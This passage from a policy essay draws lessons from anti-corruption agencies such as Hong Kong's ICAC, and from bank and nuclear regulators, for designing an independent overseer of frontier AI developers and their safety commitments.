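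Complaint numbers don't show whether corruption fell. The ICAC received 3,189 complaints in 1974, 1,700 in 1977 and 1,234 in 1978. Johnston links the drop to the amnesty for police officers, but MacLehose announced the amnesty only in November 1977, so it can't explain most of the fall. People may have had less corruption to report, or less hope that reporting it would help.

Johnston mainly argues that the ICAC could not have succeeded alone, because it needed residents who disapproved of bribery and trusted the agency enough to report it. It therefore spent decades on school lessons, youth events and neighbourhood clubs, and it acknowledged even the complaints it could not pursue. The share of complainants who gave their names rose from 35% in 1974 to almost 72% by 2002. Johnston also cites a survey from a mainland Chinese city where people disliked corruption about as much as in Hong Kong,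 but only 32% were willing to report it, compared with about 70% in Hong Kong.

So disapproval probably achieves little unless people trust whoever receives the report. But the comparison covers only two places, with very different governments. The ICAC also helped create the trust it depended on, so nobody can neatly separate the agency's contribution from the public's.

### What happens when countries create an agency

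By 2015 more than 150 countries had at least one anti-corruption agency, which is enough for statistical tests. Jenkins, Maslen and Bak (2021) summarise several of these tests for Transparency International in *The relationship between anti-corruption agencies, robust enforcement and economic development*. In a 2017 paper, Mungiu-Pippidi and Dadašov compared ratings of corruption risk in 99 countries for the ten years before and after each created its agency. They found no significant improvement on average.

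Mungiu-Pippidi (2018) reports in *Seven Steps to Control of Corruption* that countries with autonomous agencies made no more progress against corruption than countries without them. The same was true of whistleblower protection laws. Her explanation is that the rule of law is usually weak where corruption is high, so an agency has no reliable courts to take its cases to.

An average of zero can hide successes. Governments often create an agency after a scandal, when corruption may be getting worse, so keeping it from worsening further would be an achievement that the ratings do not show. The ratings also change very slowly, whatever a country does. And the average combines agencies that governments meant to use with others set up to satisfy foreign donors.

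In *Anti-Corruption Agencies*, a 2015 master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Schulz tried to separate these groups using data on 172 countries from 1996 to 2012. He compared the change in countries that created an agency with the change over the same years in countries that did not, a method called difference-in-differences. Among developing countries, agencies improved perceived control of corruption where political power was cohesive, and had no effect where many rival groups shared it. But Schulz had no direct measure of cohesion and used economic growth as a stand-in, counting a country as cohesive if it was catching up with rich countries. Growth may improve a country's reputation by itself, so the result is only suggestive.

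The evidence for independence in practice is somewhat stronger. Jenkins and colleagues describe a 2010 study by van Aaken and others, who found that across 78 countries, prosecutors' independence in practice was strongly associated with lower perceived corruption. This fits the KPK's experience, although honest governments may be more willing to leave prosecutors alone. Resources also seem to matter. Alt and Lassen found in American court data from 1977 to 2003 that prosecutors with more resources won more corruption convictions, which appeared to deter other offenders.

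Recent research hasn't changed the picture much. Tomic concludes in *Breaking Through Political Barriers* that agencies have contributed far less than people first hoped, and that formal separation from government does not protect them. Politicians can still intimidate an agency's staff informally or obstruct its cases through the police and courts. Tomic recommends training agency heads to build public support and publishing league tables of agencies' performance.

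U4's *What works in anti-corruption*, a review by a research centre on corruption, found 55 studies from 2021 to 2025 that tested some measure against corruption. Only four dealt with the quality or independence of institutions. Two found a significant effect, one a weak effect, and one, on Indonesia, found that political elites had undermined the reforms. (Across all 55 studies, 49 found at least some benefit, which may say as much about what journals publish as about what works.)

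There is also little evidence on how to design an agency. U4 notes that researchers cannot yet say whether a country should put all its anti-corruption work in one body or divide it among several. This weakens the claim that the ICAC succeeded because it combined investigation with prevention. The International Anti-Corruption Academy (IACA, 2025) has now developed a method for measuring agencies' effectiveness and surveyed 50 agencies in 46 countries. This is a start, but agencies' assessments of their own work are less reliable than independent ones.

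The evidence for audits is stronger than the evidence for agencies because researchers can assign audits at random. Fonseca and Izumi found that mayors who learned they faced a high audit risk accumulated 46% less wealth than mayors at lower risk, though the mayors reported their own wealth. Bobonis and colleagues found that random audits in Brazil cut politicians' campaign handouts by 51% in an election year.

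An AI overseer could copy Brazil's audits by choosing at random which of a developer's promised tests to repeat. It should sample tests and model releases rather than companies, because there are too few developers. The effects would probably be smaller than in Brazil, because a company spreads the risk that a mayor who steals bears personally. But within a year or two, random checks would at least show how often repeated tests fail to match the published results.

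### The famous agencies are unusual

Hong Kong and Singapore attract so much attention because their agencies succeeded. Both places are also small, rich and heavily urban, and Quah suggested in 1994 that their methods might suit only similar places. A few agencies elsewhere have done well, such as Croatia's anti-corruption bureau, which has won thousands of convictions, including one against a former prime minister. But reviewers don't always agree on which agencies have succeeded. Jenkins and colleagues count Botswana's as a relative success, while Kuris found that it lost credibility when its cases stalled.

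The best-known failures are also unusual. The KPK, the Scorpions and NABU made enemies by pursuing powerful people, and the attacks on them drew international coverage. An agency that never opens a case against anyone powerful gives politicians no reason to attack it and journalists little to write about. The famous cases therefore probably lead people to overestimate how often agencies are destroyed and underestimate how often they do nothing. An AI overseer may be more likely to become ineffective than to be abolished.

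Looking only at successful agencies also makes it easy to credit their success to features that the failed ones shared. Many disappointing agencies had broad powers and independence on paper. A 2018 index of agencies' capacity by the researcher Gemperle ranked Indonesia's KPK first in the world, but the country's parliament weakened the agency the following year.

Many of the disappointing agencies worked in countries with weak courts. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States, where courts can usually enforce a regulator's orders, so a good American regulator might do better than the average anti-corruption agency. No statistical study supports this yet, because no such regulator exists.

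### Promises that the company writes itself

A legislature defines bribery for everyone, whereas a developer writes most of its own safety commitments. This difference is a little smaller than it sounds, because a legal definition does not settle what people accept. Many Hong Kong residents long saw "tea money" as a normal reward for a favour, and the ICAC had to persuade them that it was a bribe. Still, a developer can revise the commitments it wrote, while a suspect in Hong Kong could not rewrite the bribery law.

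Enforcing a company's own promises can also discourage it from making them. A more detailed framework contains more commitments that an overseer could find the developer has broken. Anthropic's framework scored far higher than Cohere's in Stelling and colleagues' study, so strict enforcement of both would probably produce more findings against Anthropic. Both companies would then have a reason to promise less. Anti-corruption agencies have no real equivalent of this problem, since bribery remained illegal however strictly the ICAC enforced the law.

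This difference weakens the lessons about punishment. Large fines, personal liability and a requirement that the developer prove it ran a test work badly if the developer can escape them by writing a vaguer promise. They work much better once the law sets a minimum that every framework must contain, as the EU has begun to do. The difference does not affect the lessons about who appoints and pays the overseer, because an overseer who depends on the company is a problem no matter who wrote the rules.

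### Harm that cannot wait for a trial

The ICAC can watch a suspect for months while it builds a case, because one more bribe usually does limited damage. An AI overseer that found a missing safeguard on a dangerous model could not responsibly wait that long. It would have to act on weaker evidence than a criminal court requires, so it would sometimes be wrong.

Deterrence is also less useful with AI developers. Sending one corrupt official to prison warns thousands of others. Punishing a developer after a catastrophe might make its rivals more careful, but it would come too late for the victims. The ICAC's investigators are therefore a poor model for preventing catastrophes. Its Corruption Prevention Department is a better one, but it mostly gives advice, and an AI overseer would need the power to make developers follow it.

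It will also be harder to tell whether AI oversight works. Suppose good oversight cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 2% a year to 1%. The chance of ten years without one then rises from 82% (0.98¹⁰) to 90% (0.99¹⁰). Ten years without a catastrophe would be almost as likely under the worse oversight as under the better, so they would be very weak evidence that oversight works. Lawmakers would learn more by counting things that happen often, such as promised tests that a developer skipped or safeguards that failed when the overseer checked them.

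### When the suspect is a company

Politicians are the main threat to most anti-corruption agencies, while an AI overseer must also resist companies. The ICAC's work offers little evidence on resisting companies, even though most of the complaints it receives concern the private sector. In a typical private case, an employee has taken a secret payment at the expense of the employer, who is therefore the victim and may well have made the complaint. When a developer skips a test to release a model sooner, the company itself is the suspect and profits from the violation.

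Bribery of foreign officials is a closer match, because the company that pays the bribe also wins the contract. One statistical study compared firms from countries that had begun strictly enforcing their foreign bribery laws with firms from other countries. Bribery abroad fell more than twice as much in the first group. This suggests that enforcement can change how companies behave even when breaking the law is profitable. However, the basic comparison could not rule out that firms from the laxer countries had started paying more bribes, which would also widen the gap.

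In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the main American law against foreign bribery, arguing that it put American companies at a disadvantage. *What happens when corruption becomes profitable?*, from the University of Strathclyde, describes research led by Lorenzo Crippa suggesting that corruption can become more attractive to firms, and even profitable, when enforcement stops. AI developers use the same argument about foreign competition against safety rules. The parallel is close because in both cases a company that follows the rules may lose business to one that does not.

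The pause shows that protecting the overseer's job has limits. A commissioner with a secure seven-year term can ignore a minister's hints, but she may be powerless if the president suspends the law she enforces. Her term also doesn't guard against a junior colleague who hopes to work for a developer. The case for keeping companies' money and job offers away from the overseer is, if anything, stronger for AI than for corruption.

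### A few companies and fast-changing models

The ICAC polices a city of more than seven million people. An AI overseer might have only five or ten companies to watch, so it could examine all of them regularly instead of waiting for complaints. It would not need television dramas or neighbourhood clubs to learn of wrongdoing. The lesson about mass public education therefore applies only weakly to AI, except as a way to win political support.

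Johnston's point about trust still applies, but to far fewer people, because only the developer's staff know about a skipped test. They may disapprove of it as strongly as people in the mainland Chinese city disapproved of corruption, but still say nothing if they doubt that the overseer will protect them or act.

The small number of AI developers also brings the overseer closer to the companies. An AI evaluator may work with the same engineers for years and need their help to understand a model, whereas most ICAC investigators will never meet the same suspect twice. Hong Kong's experience offers little guidance on how strict conflict-of-interest rules should be for AI oversight, because the ICAC could train ordinary recruits to investigate bribery.

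Bribery has changed little since 1971, when Hong Kong passed the ordinance it still uses, but AI models change so fast that a test can become too easy within months. Detailed testing rules therefore don't belong in a statute, and it would be better to let the commission update its tests without asking the legislature. It would also be better to keep long fixed terms for commissioners. A commissioner appointed for her knowledge of today's models may know much less about those of seven years later, but shorter renewable terms would bring back the temptation to please whoever decides on renewal.

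Slow investigations are also less useful for overseeing AI developers. The Hong Kong police spent about two years investigating Godber, and a developer may replace its best model several times in that period. A late finding can still establish that executives lied about a test, so the lessons about preserving records and compelling testimony apply better to AI than those about building a case patiently.

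### Developers that can cross borders

Godber had to leave his post behind when he fled to England, whereas an AI developer can train or run a model in another country. Someone can also copy a finished model across a border in hours. Engineers, data centres and customers are much harder to move. A regulator can also use access to its market as leverage. The EU, for example, applies its rules to models sold there, regardless of where the developer trained them. This leverage is much weaker against a company that keeps a dangerous model for internal use abroad.

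Strict oversight in one country may also shift business to developers elsewhere, just as firms from laxer countries may have taken over some foreign bribery. In that case, the worldwide gain in safety would be smaller than the gain the regulator measured.

A treaty might not solve the problem. The UN Convention against Corruption left each country to decide how to make its agency independent, and many chose badly. An AI treaty would need to be more specific, for example by stating which tests a developer must run and which foreign inspectors may see the results.

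One excellent agency was nearly enough in Hong Kong, but it is less likely to be enough for AI because developers can move to other countries. Their ability to move is a weaker argument against having a national overseer at all. As long as most frontier developers keep their staff and computers in a few countries, those countries can oversee nearly all of them.

### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

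Other kinds of inspectors already deal with some of these problems. American bank examiners try to prevent bank collapses rather than punish them afterwards, and they have the legal authority that embedded AI evaluators lack. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is funded by compulsory fees from the banks it supervises, so banking has experience with levies that anti-corruption agencies don't.

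Experience with fee-funded bank supervisors is mixed. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision, another federal supervisor, which had a reputation for leniency. The Office of Thrift Supervision also depended on fees, so it had a financial reason to welcome large lenders. Congress abolished it after the financial crisis. This fairly strongly supports combining a levy on AI developers with a rule that they cannot choose their overseer.

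Bank examiners can also see a problem and fail to act on it. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had access to its records. When the bank collapsed in March 2023, they had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

Nuclear inspectors resemble AI overseers more than anti-corruption agencies do in the kind of harm they try to prevent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors before they run, stations inspectors at the plants and can order a plant to shut down. It did so at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

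The NRC has also given way to commercial pressure. In 2001 it wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to check for cracks by the end of the year, which would have required an early shutdown. The owner objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited in large part to spare the owner the cost. An AI regulator would face a similar choice if a developer asked to release a model before a test was finished.

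Formal independence does not guarantee results from these regulators either. A study of EU competition agencies from 1993 to 2009 found that their formal independence had no significant effect on consumer prices or foreign investment.

Bank examiners are probably the best precedent for everyday oversight of AI developers, and nuclear inspectors for deciding whether a dangerous model may run. Both have the advantage of established standards, which AI mostly lacks. But they depend heavily on records the company keeps, and their routines work best when the company is reasonably honest. Anti-corruption investigators are a more useful precedent when a developer may be lying, because they expect suspects to hide evidence, frighten witnesses and complain to powerful friends.
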